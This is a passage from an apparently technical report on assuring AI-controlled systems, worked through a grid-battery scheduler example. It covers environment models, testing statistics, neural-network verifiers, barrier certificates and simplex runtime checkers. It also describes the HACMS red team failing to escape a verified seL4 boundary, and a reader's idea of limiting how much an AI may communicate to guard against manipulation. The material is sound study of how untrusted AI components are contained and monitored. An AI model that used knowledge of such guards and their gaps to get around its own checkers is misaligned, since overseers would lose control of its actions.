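Suppose the battery runs at full power every day, and "too hot" means above 55 °C, the temperature at which the separate check cuts the power. With clean filters, the cells stay below 55 °C throughout the operating domain. With the dirtiest filters, they exceed it whenever the air is above 23 °C, which happens on 40 days a year. The cautious answer is therefore that the cells get too hot on 40 days in 365, or 11% of days.

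Nothing supports treating every value of r as equally likely, which would give a lower figure. A filter that clogs in June stays clogged until somebody cleans it, so the battery could have the worst value of r all summer.

### What caution costs

To keep the cells at or below 55 °C, the scheduler has to assume the largest rise in the range. The table shows the highest power it can use under that assumption.

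| Range for the rise at full power | Outside air at 15 °C | Outside air at 35 °C |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly 16 °C | 100% | 100% |
| 16 to 32 °C | 100% | 79% |
| 16 to 80 °C | 71% | 50% |

The 79% comes from solving 35 + 32 × p² = 55, which gives p = 0.79. With the middle range, the battery loses a fifth of its power on a very hot afternoon, when electricity may be expensive. With the widest range, it could run at full power only if the outside air were at −25 °C or below, which is outside its operating domain.

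Critics doubt that anyone can find a range wide enough to be true and narrow enough to be useful. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used tool for property-based testing, called the claim "risible" in a comment on Ammann's reply. The range of 16 to 32 °C is clearly useful for the battery, so the dispute is whether the engineers have good evidence for the upper limit of 32 °C.

Better evidence can also recover some of the lost power. The scheduler can use full power even at 35 °C (35 + 20 = 55) if an airflow sensor confirms that the filters are clean enough to keep the rise at or below 20 °C, but the safety case then depends on the sensor.

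### Checking the model against measurements

Engineers should test the model on measurements they did not use to build it. A range is easier to refute than a probability. If the model's upper limit for the temperature rise at full power is 32 °C, one reliable reading of 35 °C proves that the limit is too low. But if the model predicts 40 days a year above 23 °C and one summer has 55, the model may be wrong or the summer may have been unusual, and engineers need many years of records to tell which.

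A range can also pass every test because it is too wide. Almost any measurement would fall within the range of 16 to 80 °C, so a report on the model should give the width of each range as well as the number of readings that fell outside it.

Operating records cannot provide enough evidence on their own. The earlier calculation for the battery allowed the model a failure probability of 0.0002 per year. The utility would need about 15,000 battery-years of records without a failure to show with 95% confidence that the model meets this limit. Most of the records would also come from mild days with fairly clean filters, which provide little evidence about the worst case.

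The engineers can instead create the worst case. On a cool day they could block the filter, run the battery at full power and measure the temperature rise. If it is 28 °C, the limit of 32 °C leaves a margin of four degrees. Someone still has to judge whether that is enough to cover whatever the test did not include, such as older cells that produce more heat.

A model can be good enough for its original purpose without being good enough for a safety case. Ammann gives the example of a table-tennis robot that Google DeepMind trained in simulation. The contact between the ball and the bat's soft rubber was the hardest part to model, and the engineers represented it with three extra springs. She says this was good enough to beat most human players, but acknowledges that nobody has certified how far the springs can differ from real rubber. The robot may lose a point when the model is occasionally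 wrong, but a safety case for the battery needs a limit on the model's error.

### Comparing the model with reality during operation

A model that was true when the engineers tested it can become false as the equipment ages. This is called drift, and the battery can watch for it by solving the equation for the rise:

r = (T − A) / p².

Suppose the estimate is 18 °C in April, 24 °C in June and 29 °C in August. Every value is within the range, so the proof still applies, but the trend shows that somebody should clean the filter soon. If the estimate passes 32 °C, the model is wrong and the proof no longer covers the battery, so a backup controller should take over.

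The backup must not depend on the assumption that has just failed. In a self-driving car example, Dalrymple and colleagues give the backup system its own environment model, with weaker assumptions about the surroundings and a shorter list of rules to satisfy. The battery's backup controller sets the power to zero, so it does not depend on how well the filters work at full power. It still relies on the assumption that an idle cell does not keep heating itself, which may be false for a damaged cell.

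The monitor is also unreliable at low power. At a tenth of full power, p² is 0.01, so the rise is only 0.16 °C with clean filters and 0.32 °C with the dirtiest. An ordinary thermometer cannot reliably tell these apart. If a battery idles through a mild spring, its filters could clog unnoticed until the first heatwave, when the grid needs full power. A short run at full power every week would reveal the problem earlier.

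Hatfield-Dodds considers runtime monitoring an excellent idea but says it would be pointless for anyone who believed they had a guarantee. This is a fair complaint about the word "guaranteed" but a weaker one about the design, because the proof holds only while the model is true, and the monitor partly checks whether it is.

### The objection that the world is too complex

Andrew Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) argues that proofs apply to symbols and that nobody can turn the relevant parts of the world into symbols accurately enough. One of his examples is the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Its engineers used formal verification to show that the onboard software was free of certain internal faults, but they proved nothing about the landing itself or what would happen if a transistor failed. About half of all Mars missions have failed,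 and Dickson cites an analysis that attributes only about 20% of the risk to software.

His biological example is even harder. He argues that engineers would have to simulate a new virus's effects on a human body for years to prove that it is harmless. In 2022 a leading research group simulated one very simple cell for 20 minutes of its life. A human body has about 36 trillion cells, most of them far more complicated.

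Ammann replies that a cautious model can omit most of this detail. To show that a virus cannot infect people, scientists could check whether any of its proteins, paired with any protein on the surface of human cells, would let the virus in. For each pair, they would need to model only a tiny patch of cell membrane. She accepts that the test would also reject some useful gene therapies, and that the wider system of biological defence she builds on it is beyond current capabilities.

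Her reply shows that a full simulation is unnecessary for one question, but it does not cover all of Dickson's questions. He also mentions genetic material inserted directly into human cells. That material would not need to get past the membrane in the same way. And the test is sound only if scientists never miss a pair that binds, which is a strong claim about chemistry they do not fully understand.

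Restricting the task can avoid the problem. Steve Omohundro, one of Dalrymple's co-authors, says in a comment on Ammann's reply that his proposal for DNA synthesis machines never required a computer to decide which sequences are harmful. A biosafety board would approve a list of safe sequences, and the machine would make only those. The proof would then cover comparing sequences and protecting the machine from tampering, while the board would make the judgement about biology.

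Similarly, the objection from complexity is much weaker for the battery, because nobody needs to predict the movement of each ion to calculate an upper limit on the heat a cell produces. But the Mars rover example still matters, because a proof about the scheduler's software alone would leave out fans, filters and wiring.

Dickson also doubts that AI will make the harder cases feasible in time. He expects it to help more with proofs than with models, which have already taken experts millions of hours. Ammann is more optimistic, but the dispute matters less for a battery, because its engineers can write the model themselves.

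### The objection that measurements are too poor

Even a perfect model needs data on the initial state of the world. Dickson points out that a multi-year project at Google mapped only about a millionth of a human brain, and that map took 1.4 petabytes of data. A simulation of a whole person would need far more.

Ammann answers that complete starting data are needed only for exact predictions. If a model uses ranges, knowing that every cell starts between 28 and 32 °C can be enough to prove that none will exceed 60 °C.

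This works well when errors shrink with time, as they do in the battery. A cell that starts two degrees warmer than the thermometer shows will lose the extra heat, and after a few hours its temperature depends almost entirely on the air, the power and the filters. It works badly for the weather, because the range of possible outcomes soon becomes too wide to be useful.

Poor measurements still reduce performance. If the battery has few thermometers, the hottest cell might be four degrees warmer than any reading. The scheduler must then aim for 51 °C instead of 55 °C, and on a 35 °C day its highest power falls from 79% to 71%. The utility can decide whether more thermometers would cost less than the lost power. Dickson's objection is therefore mostly about cost in this case, provided that four degrees is the largest difference.

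He also points out that a buyer who receives a proof about a machine cannot easily confirm that it describes the machine in front of them, with no defects or hidden changes. Ammann suggests using cryptographic methods to link the proof to a particular system, together with tamper-resistant hardware. These can show that the scheduler runs the verified software, but not that a technician fitted the right filter.

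The utility needs regular physical inspections for that. Dickson expects AI companies to refuse the inspections his objection would require, but a utility already has to inspect its own battery.

### The objection that people are unpredictable

Dalrymple and colleagues agree that nobody is likely to write a model of human behaviour that is both accurate and easy to understand. They propose using ranges here too. The model lists the things a person might do, without probabilities, and the proof has to hold for all of them.

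The range of human actions is easy to specify if equipment limits what people can do. Suppose the battery's control panel has three buttons. The engineers can write a model in which someone may press any of them, in any order and at any time. This includes malicious presses, so the engineers don't need to know people's motives.

A technician with tools could do far more, such as swap two wires, fit the wrong cells or park a van against the air intake. If the model allowed everything a person could do to a battery, no scheduler would pass, because the person could set the container on fire. The engineers therefore have to exclude some actions, and each exclusion is an assumption that needs its own evidence, such as a lock, a training record or a sensor that detects blocked air. The objection still partly applies, even in this narrow domain.

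This objection applies almost fully to a system that talks to people. A reader of Ammann's reply asked how anyone could produce a sound over-approximation of human psychology. Another reader suggested assuming that nobody can be manipulated by fewer than N bits of information, and then limiting how much the AI may communicate, but admitted that nobody knows a good value for N. The question doesn't arise for the battery scheduler, which sends one number to a power converter and nothing to any person.

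### Effects that nobody put in the model

In his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds objects more broadly that reality is partly unknown as well as complicated. A developer who proves a system safe in a world model must therefore still convince people that the model matches the world. He would rather developers spent their time on direct threat modelling, which means stating what they are worried about and why it would or wouldn't happen.

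Moving the problem can still make it easier, because the utility can test several of its five assumptions with a thermometer and a blocked filter. The work also includes threat modelling, since engineers must think of a danger before they can include it in the model.

But a wide range protects only against errors in quantities in the model. The engineers could allow for a temperature rise of anywhere from 0 to 1,000 °C and still have no variable for flammable gas. A monitor that compares temperatures with predictions would not detect the gas either.

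Dalrymple and colleagues answer such objections by saying that every safety strategy relies on assumptions about the world, and that a model at least makes them explicit. They add that if nobody can model the world well enough to ensure that a rule is followed, presumably nobody can ensure it at all. The first point is sound, but neither is a reason for the utility to believe that its own model is complete.

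A narrow domain reduces this risk because a sealed container has fewer unknown influences than a city or a human body, and engineers can learn from accidents at similar sites. They cannot use the model itself to calculate how much risk remains. The utility could run the equipment at a test site away from people, in conditions worse than the model allows, and look for anything the equations did not predict. A test that damaged a few cells and sampled the air might have revealed the gas.

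## Showing that the system meets the specification

Once the utility has a hazard specification and an environment model, it must show that the scheduler keeps the battery within its limits in every situation the model allows. It can test the scheduler, prove a mathematical statement about it, or check each decision during operation and block the unsafe ones. The auditors must correct any faults in the specification, because none of these methods can.

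| Route | What it shows | What it assumes | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing | Failures are rarer than a stated limit, with a stated confidence | The trials resemble real use | The number of trials |
| Proof | No failure can occur in any situation the model allows | The environment model is true and the proof software is correct | Expert work, computing time and a limit on the size of the AI system |
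| Runtime checks | No action that fails the check takes effect | The checker, its sensors and the backup controller all work | Lost performance |

### Testing

Suppose the scheduler fails in any one trial with probability p, and the trials are independent. The probability that it passes n trials in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find a 95% upper limit on p, engineers ask how large p could be before a clean run would have less than a 5% chance:

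(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

p ≈ 3/n.

A failure rate limit of 1 in 10,000 requires about 30,000 trials without a failure, and a limit of 1 in a million requires about 3 million.

For the battery, one trial could be one simulated year. The utility had calculated that the probability of breaking any listed limit could be at most 0.0001 per year, so the scheduler would have to complete about 30,000 simulated years without a violation. This would take three and a half days if a computer simulates a year in ten seconds, but 30 years with 1,000 real batteries. Simulation is the only practical choice, but the result then depends on the environment model.

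If the scheduler fails once in n trials, the 95% limit rises to about 4.7/n, so the utility needs 47,000 trials instead of 30,000. The utility can count all of these trials only if it leaves the scheduler unchanged, because retraining the network to remove the fault creates a new scheduler, and testing must start again.

The trials must also resemble real use. Suppose the scheduler always fails when a fan stops during a heatwave, which happens once every 500 years on average. A simulator that draws only on mild summers could run for 30,000 simulated years without a failure, although the true failure rate is 0.002 per year, 20 times the limit. The trials must also be independent, so it is a mistake to replay the same ten summers thousands of times.

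The engineers can instead test the dangerous combination on its own. If the scheduler passes 3,000 varied trials of a fan failure in a heatwave, its failure rate in years with that combination is probably below 0.001. If such years occur with a probability of at most 0.002, they then add at most 0.001 × 0.002 = 0.000002 to the yearly risk. Even good trials give little protection against someone who forges the price data, because an attacker can search for an input that causes a failure.

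Testing alone is an impractical way to show that a system meets the strictest targets. Critical failures in commercial aircraft must occur no more than about once in a billion hours. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, calculate that supporting this would take about a billion hours of testing, or 115,000 years. Even with 1,000 copies running at once, it would take more than a century. With no other information, n hours of testing without a failure gives only about a 50% chance of another n hours without one.

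Aircraft makers need far less testing because they already have good reasons to think the system has no dangerous faults. If engineers are 95% confident of this beforehand, n hours of testing without a failure can support a prediction of about 10n more. The tests also don't have to justify the whole fleet's lifetime at once. If the first year of service will involve 100,000 flying hours, 10,000 hours of testing may be enough to begin, and the first year's record then supports the prediction for the second. Bloomfield and Rushby warn that this argument may not apply to AI components, because the prior confidence comes from understanding how the system works, and nobody understands a trained network in that way. They think testing could still provide adequate assurance for AI with a specific function and only modest safety requirements.

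### Proving a property of a neural network

However many inputs engineers test, they leave others in between untested. A neural-network verifier is a program that analyzes whole ranges of inputs at once. It can do this because a trained network is a long formula, made mostly of multiplications, additions and simple operations such as max(0, z), which replaces negative numbers with zero.

Consider a toy scheduler with one input, x, which runs from 0 to 1 as electricity gets cheaper. Its output is the charging power y in megawatts:

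h₁ = max(0, x), h₂ = max(0, x − 0.5), y = h₁ − h₂.

Suppose the specification requires that y never exceed 0.8. The verifier first puts the whole range of x through the formula. This gives h₁ between 0 and 1 and h₂ between 0 and 0.5, so y is at most 1 − 0 = 1. This bound is above 0.8, so it doesn't show whether the system meets the specification. The bound is too high because it combines the largest h₁ with the smallest h₂, and no single value of x produces both.

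The verifier therefore splits the range at 0.5. For x up to 0.5, h₂ is zero, so y = x, which is at most 0.5. For x above 0.5, neither maximum operation changes its input, so y = x − (x − 0.5) = 0.5. The power is thus at most 0.5 megawatts for every x in the range, including values nobody tested.

This method is called branch and bound. Its running time can grow very fast because each max(0, z) has two cases, so a network with 300 of them could have 2³⁰⁰ combinations, a 91-digit number. Practical verifiers compute tighter bounds than the ones above, so they can check many combinations together and split into cases only when necessary.

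### ACAS Xu

The standard test case for these tools is ACAS Xu, a system that advises uncrewed aircraft which way to turn to avoid a collision. It belongs to the ACAS X family, whose designers computed the best advice for each situation and stored it in a table. Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026), in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, report that the raw results take up hundreds of gigabytes. Even a horizontal table with about 180 times fewer entries exceeds 2 gigabytes, while a current flight computer has about half a gigabyte of memory.

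Researchers trained neural networks to reproduce the table in a thousandth of the space. According to *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2019), the networks performed as well as the table in simulation, but their output was hard to guarantee. The prototype had 45 networks, each with 300 neurons, five inputs describing the two aircraft and five possible pieces of advice.

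*Reluplex* (2017) introduced a verifier that could handle networks ten times larger than earlier methods, and applied it to these prototypes. The researchers checked ten properties, including whether the network advises a strong right turn when another aircraft approaches from the left. Some checks took seconds and others took days or never finished.

By 2026 the same problem had become routine. In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) posed 186 combinations of network and property to check, with a limit of 116 seconds for each. Three tools settled all of them. The property held in 139 cases. In the other 47, the tools found a counterexample, meaning a specific encounter in which the network breaks the rule.

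After finding a counterexample, engineers may want to know how often such encounters occur. *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation* (2026) describes a tool that calculates lower and upper bounds on the probability of unsafe advice, given a distribution of encounters. This method falls between testing and proof. It covers whole regions of inputs, but the bounds are useful only if the distribution resembles real air traffic.

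The ten properties also cover only part of the task, so a network can satisfy all of them and still give bad advice in encounters they don't cover. *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* (2026) compared networks with the original table and found that the networks were consistently less accurate where the right advice was to turn than where it was "clear of conflict". Average accuracy over all situations can hide this weakness because it mixes dangerous encounters with harmless ones.

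Because the table gives the right answer for every listed situation, engineers can check the network against every entry. Christensen and colleagues did this for simplified versions of the system. Their networks reproduced at least 97% of the entries, and a small extra table, called a safety net, stored the correct advice for the rest. The computer checks the extra table first and uses the network only if the situation isn't there. The combination makes no errors in any listed situation, and it is almost 1,000 times smaller than the original table for horizontal advice and more than 10 times smaller for vertical advice.

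The guarantee applies only to those grid points, not to the situations between them. The full aircraft systems also have up to 10,000 times more situations than the simplified ones. Few tasks come with such a table. The battery task does not, so the utility has to rely on general properties.

### What verifiers could handle in 2026

The annual competition gives the best picture of the current limits. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports results for tools from 8 teams on 25 sets of problems. In 2026 there were 13 tools and 30 sets. The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 questions in the main track, or 94%. The table gives the best result by any tool on some of the sets.

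| Task | Parameters in the network | Inputs that can vary | Questions settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stability of a small drone | 275 | 6 | 80 of 80 |
| Aircraft advice (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 5 | 186 of 186 |
| Power-grid settings | 4,000 to 680,000 | 22 to 402 | 68 of 69 |
| Generating images of a car at a given distance | 500,000 to 68 million | 5 | 20 of 21 |
| Sorting small photographs into 100 classes | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 160 of 200 |

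The number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. The image generators are up to 18 times larger than the biggest photograph classifier, yet the tools did better on them, probably because only five inputs vary and each stays within a small range.

The grid problems are the closest to the battery scheduler. A network predicts settings for generators, and the verifier checks whether line loads, voltages and generator outputs can exceed their limits by more than a tolerance. The proofs cover only small changes to demand patterns for which engineers already know a workable solution. A battery scheduler with 20 inputs and a few thousand parameters would be well within the size these tools can handle, although a proof over its whole operating domain would be harder than one around a single demand pattern.

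For photographs, the property usually checked is that a classifier still gives the right answer when every pixel changes by a tiny amount. This is useful against some kinds of tampering, but it does not show that the classifier recognises pedestrians, and nobody has a formula for what a pedestrian looks like to check it against.

Making a network verifiable can also reduce its accuracy. Ladner and colleagues include networks trained in a way that makes proofs possible. One sorts photographs into ten classes and is right 84% of the time. A verifier could confirm for only 66% of the photographs that the answer was right and would stay the same if each pixel changed by up to 2 steps out of 255. Another network is right 57% of the time, and the verifier could confirm this for 35% of photographs with changes of up to 8 steps.

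Systems that process language are even harder to verify. One set in the competition concerns a network of about 4,000 parameters that sorts sentences, for example by whether a user is asking if they are talking to a machine. A separate language model first turns each sentence into 30 numbers, and the proof covers only what happens to those numbers. Even so, 662 of the 1,080 properties were false. The largest network in the 2026 competition has 138 million parameters, while a frontier model may have a trillion. The deeper problem is writing down the range of conversations and the property to prove, which a larger computer would not solve.

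Verifiers also make mistakes. Eight of the 13 tools gave at least one wrong answer or failed to provide a valid counterexample. The winner did so once, another leading tool 94 times, and an unfinished tool 955 times, partly because of a bug introduced late. Organisers usually do not know the right answer, so they catch a false proof only if another tool finds a counterexample. Many verifiers also assume exact arithmetic, but computers round their results, so a network may slightly violate a property in practice even when the proof is mathematically correct.

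The second-placed tool, Vibecheck, had no recorded errors. Its developers built it in two months with the AI programming tool Claude Code. This suggests that AI is making verifiers easier to write, but one competition without recorded errors doesn't prove that a verifier is correct.

It is safer for the verifier to output a proof certificate, so that the user doesn't have to trust the verifier itself. The competition's organisers want to require this eventually. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) used a proof-producing version of the verifier Marabou, and included every set of competition problems on which that version scaled reasonably well. There were four, including ACAS Xu and the sentence classifiers, so certified answers are still limited to the smaller networks.

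*Vancomycert* (2026) trains a network for a drug-delivery system and proves that it meets a safety specification, but work remains even for this narrow medical task. The paper acknowledges that its tools did not produce a complete certificate, so a bug in the solver could invalidate the result. It took a lot of time to train the network, find a property strong enough to imply safety, and prove that the network has it. The paper also does not evaluate how well the network doses patients, since its aim was to show that the method works.

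### A certificate for behaviour over time

A proof about one decision does not cover what happens after a thousand decisions, so engineers can use a barrier function, a certificate that reduces a question about all future time to one about a single step.

Take the battery's temperature. In the environment model, steady running brings a cell to A + r × p², the air temperature plus a rise of at most 32 °C at full power. Suppose that in each five-minute step the cell closes a tenth of the gap between its present temperature T and that final value. Its next temperature T′ is

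T′ = 0.9 × T + 0.1 × (A + r × p²).

A barrier function B assigns a number to every state of the battery. It proves that the battery never reaches a hazardous state if three conditions hold:

- B is zero or less in every state in which the battery may start.
- B is above zero in every hazardous state.
- If B is zero or less now, it is still zero or less after the next step.

To become hazardous, the battery would have to move from a state where B is zero or less to one where B is positive. The third condition rules this out at every step.

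Let B = T − 55, and suppose the battery always starts at 55 °C or below. The first condition then holds. A hazardous cell is above 60 °C, where B is more than 5, so the second holds too. For the third, suppose the scheduler always chooses a power for which A + 32 × p² is at most 55. If T is at most 55, then

T′ ≤ 0.9 × 55 + 0.1 × 55 = 55.

So B is still zero or less. The temperature moves steadily from T to T′ within each step, so it doesn't exceed 55 °C in between either. These few lines of arithmetic cover the battery's whole life, as long as the environment model is true. They also give the verifier a simple property to prove, which is that the network's power never exceeds the limit for the current air temperature.

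The third condition allows more power when the cells are cool, since it only requires T′ to be at most 55. At an air temperature of 35 °C, the battery can run at full power until its cells reach about 53.7 °C. The limit falls to the 79% calculated earlier for steady running only when the cells reach 55 °C.

The same idea works with probabilities. If B is never negative, is at least 1 in every hazardous state, and does not rise on average from one step to the next, then the probability of ever reaching a hazard is at most the starting value of B. For the same reason, a gambler who begins a fair game with £1 has at most a 1% chance of ever holding £100. If B can rise by an average of c per step, the bound becomes the starting value plus c times the number of steps. The specification allowed a probability of 0.00005 per year for overheating, so over the scheduler's 105,000 steps a year, c could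 be at most about 5 in 10 billion, even with a starting value of zero.

Finding a barrier function is hard when many quantities interact, so researchers train neural networks to propose them. Each proposal needs checking because it may be wrong. Ladner and colleagues included 12 such networks, for control tasks with two to six quantities. The best tools confirmed six and found counterexamples to the other six.

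### Runtime checks and the simplex design

Instead of proving that the AI always chooses well, engineers can check each choice before it takes effect. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) presents this as a practical complement to proof while complete verification of realistic systems with learned parts is out of reach. The usual arrangement is the simplex design, which engineers first used to try out new, complex controllers on safety-critical machines. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) describes its three parts: a high-performance controller that nobody trusts, a simple safe controller, and a monitor that chooses between them. Here these are the AI, the backup controller and the checker. They work as follows:

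1. The AI proposes an action.
2. The checker calculates the worst state that the action could lead to, according to the environment model.
3. The checker tests whether the backup controller could still keep the system safe from that state onwards.
4. If it could, the action takes effect. If not, the backup controller takes over at once.

The test in step 3 can reject an action even if the action itself causes no harm. Suppose a delivery robot is moving at 3 metres per second towards a wall 10 metres away, and its brakes reduce its speed by 1 metre per second every second. It needs v²/2 metres to stop from speed v. The AI proposes to speed up to 4 metres per second over the next second. The robot would cover 3.5 metres and still be 6.5 metres from the wall, but it would then need 8 metres to stop. The checker therefore rejects the action, and the backup brakes from 3 metres per second, which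 takes 4.5 metres.

Every action that passes the check leaves the robot in a state from which the backup can stop it, so the backup can still stop the robot if the next action fails. As in the containment proof for PocketFlow, this holds however the AI chose its action. An accident requires an error in the checker, its sensors, the environment model or the backup, so the engineers can concentrate their proofs and tests on these smaller parts.

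For the battery, the check uses the barrier function. An action passes if T′ is at most 55 °C even when r is 32. The backup sets the power to zero, and an idle cell at 55 °C will cool as long as the air is at 40 °C or below. The checker is one line of arithmetic, so proving it correct is far easier than proving a network correct.

The AI's quality still matters if the safeguard is imperfect. Suppose the scheduler proposes an unsafe action 10 times a year, and the checker or backup fails 1 time in 100,000. The probability of a violation is about 0.0001 per year, which just fits the utility's allowance. If a software update makes the scheduler propose 1,000 unsafe actions a year, that probability rises to 0.01. The utility should therefore count rejected actions and investigate any increase.

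### What the checker can observe

Bloomfield and Rushby place methods on a scale. At one end, engineers try to make the AI itself trustworthy. Bloomfield and Rushby favour the other end, where engineers rely entirely on conventional guards for safety. They call a system "assuredly guarded" if its guard uses no AI, either to observe the world or to choose an action. Their example is a drone that must stay inside a fixed block of airspace. An ordinary navigation system can detect when the drone is about to leave, and an ordinary guidance system can turn it back.

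A self-driving car is much harder to guard, because the checker needs the locations of pedestrians, which the car usually finds with AI. In Arizona in 2018, an Uber test car's sensors detected a woman pushing a bicycle more than five seconds before the car hit and killed her. The software classified her in turn as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle, and never correctly predicted her path. A checker that relied on the software's output would have made the same error.

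Giving the checker separate sensors and software helps. But as with the camera and radar in the fault tree, engineers can multiply the failure rates only if the failures are independent. Bloomfield and Rushby doubt that anyone can show independence, because some situations are hard for every system. They recommend several layers instead, as in a nuclear plant, where one system runs the plant, another keeps it within a safe range, and a simple, strongly assured system shuts it down. The middle layer does not need strong assurance, because its job is to make shutdowns rare.

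The battery is more like the drone than the car, because thermometers, voltmeters and a gas detector can measure every quantity on its list of limits, and none of them uses AI. This is a large practical advantage of choosing a narrow task whose hazards simple instruments can measure.

### What the checks cost

A backup controller usually performs worse than the AI, and every takeover loses some performance. Suppose the air is at 35 °C and the scheduler keeps requesting full power. The cells warm up, the checker rejects the next request, the backup sets the power to zero for five minutes, and the cycle repeats. The cells' long-run average temperature is 35 + 32 × f degrees, where f is the share of time at full power. Since the cells must stay at or below 55 °C, f can be at most 62.5%. A scheduler that requested a steady 79% would never trigger the backup and would deliver a quarter more energy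 under the same temperature limit.

Engineers can reduce the loss with a safety filter, which replaces a rejected action with the nearest permitted one. Here the filter would lower the power to 79% instead of cutting it to zero. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2026) points out that filters have to solve an optimisation problem during operation and can make the controls switch rapidly back and forth.

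In the simplex design, the AI has more freedom when engineers can prove that the backup will recover from more states. If they have to assume a wet floor, which halves the robot's braking strength, its highest permitted speed at 10 metres from the wall falls from about 3.6 to 2.7 metres per second. The robot then has to go slowly on dry floors too, unless the checker can tell them apart. Jäger and colleagues reduce this restriction for mobile robots by using several backup controllers and working out during operation which states each can recover from. In their tests, the system remained safe when they introduced faults. In Neural Simplex, a variant described in *Synergistic Simplex* (2026), the backup shares some information with the AI controller so that the backup takes over less often.

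Frequent takeovers can be dangerous as well as inefficient, since a car that brakes hard for no good reason may be hit from behind. Bloomfield and Rushby see a difficult choice between simple guards, which may intervene too crudely to be acceptable, and guards that use AI to act earlier and more gently, which nobody can fully assure. They suggest using several simple guards, each for a particular setting, such as heavy traffic or an open motorway.

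A system can also fail at its task even if each action it takes is safe. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) notes that most runtime checks for vehicles cover immediate dangers such as collisions, and adds a check on whether the vehicle can still complete its route. The battery's checker would let the scheduler sell all the stored energy at noon, so the utility would need the separate rule about keeping enough for the clinic.

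### Verified software under attack

The best field evidence that proofs can protect a real machine comes from DARPA's HACMS programme. *The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017) describes how a Red Team of professional attackers began by breaking into every vehicle in the programme. In one case they took over a small quadcopter in flight and crashed its operator's computer.

Engineers then replaced most of the quadcopter's software with about 80,000 lines of what they called high-assurance code. They proved that the new software was free of memory errors, which attackers often exploit, and that it discarded every message that lacked valid credentials or was in the wrong format. They also proved that every valid message that reached the aircraft would eventually take effect. The Red Team had the source code and design documents but could not break in during the six weeks it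 was given.

The next test was closer to the problem of guarding an AI. The engineers added an unverified camera program running on Linux and separated it from the flight software with the verified seL4 microkernel. They gave the Red Team full control of the Linux side. The team destroyed the camera program but could not escape from its part of the computer or disturb the flight, even when they attacked while the aircraft was in the air. A full-sized Boeing helicopter with the same protection also withstood the attack, and its safety pilot noticed no difference in handling. Later versions had a verified monitor that kept the aircraft within a set area, whatever the other software did.

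The HACMS result supports the plan of putting an untrusted component behind a small, verified boundary. That component could have been a neural network, because the proof about seL4 does not depend on what runs beside it. HACMS did not prove anything about whether the camera program's outputs were correct, and six weeks of failed attacks do not measure how often a later attack might succeed.

The programme also excluded several dangers from the start. The engineers assumed that the hardware was correct and that attackers had no physical access to the vehicle. The proof about messages did not cover radio jamming, which could stop messages from arriving. Fisher and colleagues focused on errors in the code and left out other security problems, such as weak passwords and careless users. For the battery, similar proofs would not cover a failed thermometer or a technician who bypasses the checker.

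Verifying the seL4 core took much more work than writing it. The core has about 10,000 lines of code, and its proof has about 480,000. Designing and writing the code took two person-years, the proof took 11, and building better proof tools took another nine. The verified core was only slightly slower than an unverified one, taking 227 processor cycles instead of 206 for a standard operation. Fisher and colleagues advise engineers to verify only the parts that safety depends on, and to write the code and its proof together.

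A system can have faults even when the proof about it is correct. CompCert is a compiler, a program that translates source code into machine instructions, and its developers had proved that its translations were faithful. In 2011 researchers tested several compilers with random programs and reported 325 bugs. A few were in CompCert, in a part that the proof did not cover and in its description of the hardware. The tests found no mistranslations in the verified part after six years of computer time.

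## What industries and regulators require in practice

Few AI systems in commercial use come with a machine-checked proof. Developers mostly combine tests, operating records and expert judgement in a safety case for a regulator, a customer or an outside auditor. Safety cases for driverless taxis are among the best documented. The health service in England uses a simpler kind of safety case for software.

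### Waymo's safety case

Waymo, a sister company of Google, reports in a filing to California's utilities regulator that it provides more than 450,000 paid passenger trips a week in driverless cars in California, Arizona, Georgia and Texas.

*Building a Credible Case for Safety* (Favarò, Fraade-Blanar and colleagues, 2023) explains how Waymo argues that its driverless ride-hailing service is safe. The case covers the whole service, including dispatching, roadside help and the staff who advise cars remotely. Each version applies to a stated vehicle, operating domain, way of operating and fleet size. Its top claim is the "absence of unreasonable risk", which in car-industry standards means that there is no remaining risk that society would judge unacceptable.

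The company sorts hazards into architectural, behavioural and in-service operational ones. For example, a faulty sensor mount would be architectural, pulling out in front of a cyclist behavioural, and stopping where a fire engine needs to pass operational. For behavioural hazards, the team writes acceptance criteria, which are statements of how well the car must perform, and classifies each by five questions:

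- How severe could the harm be?
- Did the car start the conflict or respond to somebody else's mistake?
- Does the criterion concern obeying traffic law, avoiding conflicts or avoiding collisions?
- Is the car working normally or with a fault?
- Does the criterion judge single events or overall rates?

The classification helps the team find gaps. For instance, one of Waymo's test programmes compares the car with a model of an attentive human driver in situations that could end in a collision. The car must do at least as well as the model across groups of situations and types of road user. The programme covers only cars without faults, in conflicts that somebody else starts, and it gives weaker evidence about the most severe collisions, so other methods have to fill these gaps.

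The safety case is a set of tables in ordinary English. Each row states an argument, the situation it applies to, the evidence, the limitations, and the alternatives the team rejected. Certified safety experts who did not develop the test methods lead the writing. The people who run each method then check that the text describes it correctly, and another internal reviewer looks for bias.

Favarò and colleagues published their method but not the safety case, so an outsider cannot use their paper to check whether the hazard list is complete.

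### An audit of the process, and the school buses

In November 2025, Waymo (2025) announced that TÜV SÜD, a German testing and certification company, had audited its safety case programme over several months. The auditors read Waymo's policies on writing claims and finding evidence, and interviewed staff to check that they followed those policies. By Waymo's account, the programme conformed to an industry guide to assessing safety cases and an international standard, ISO 15026-2.

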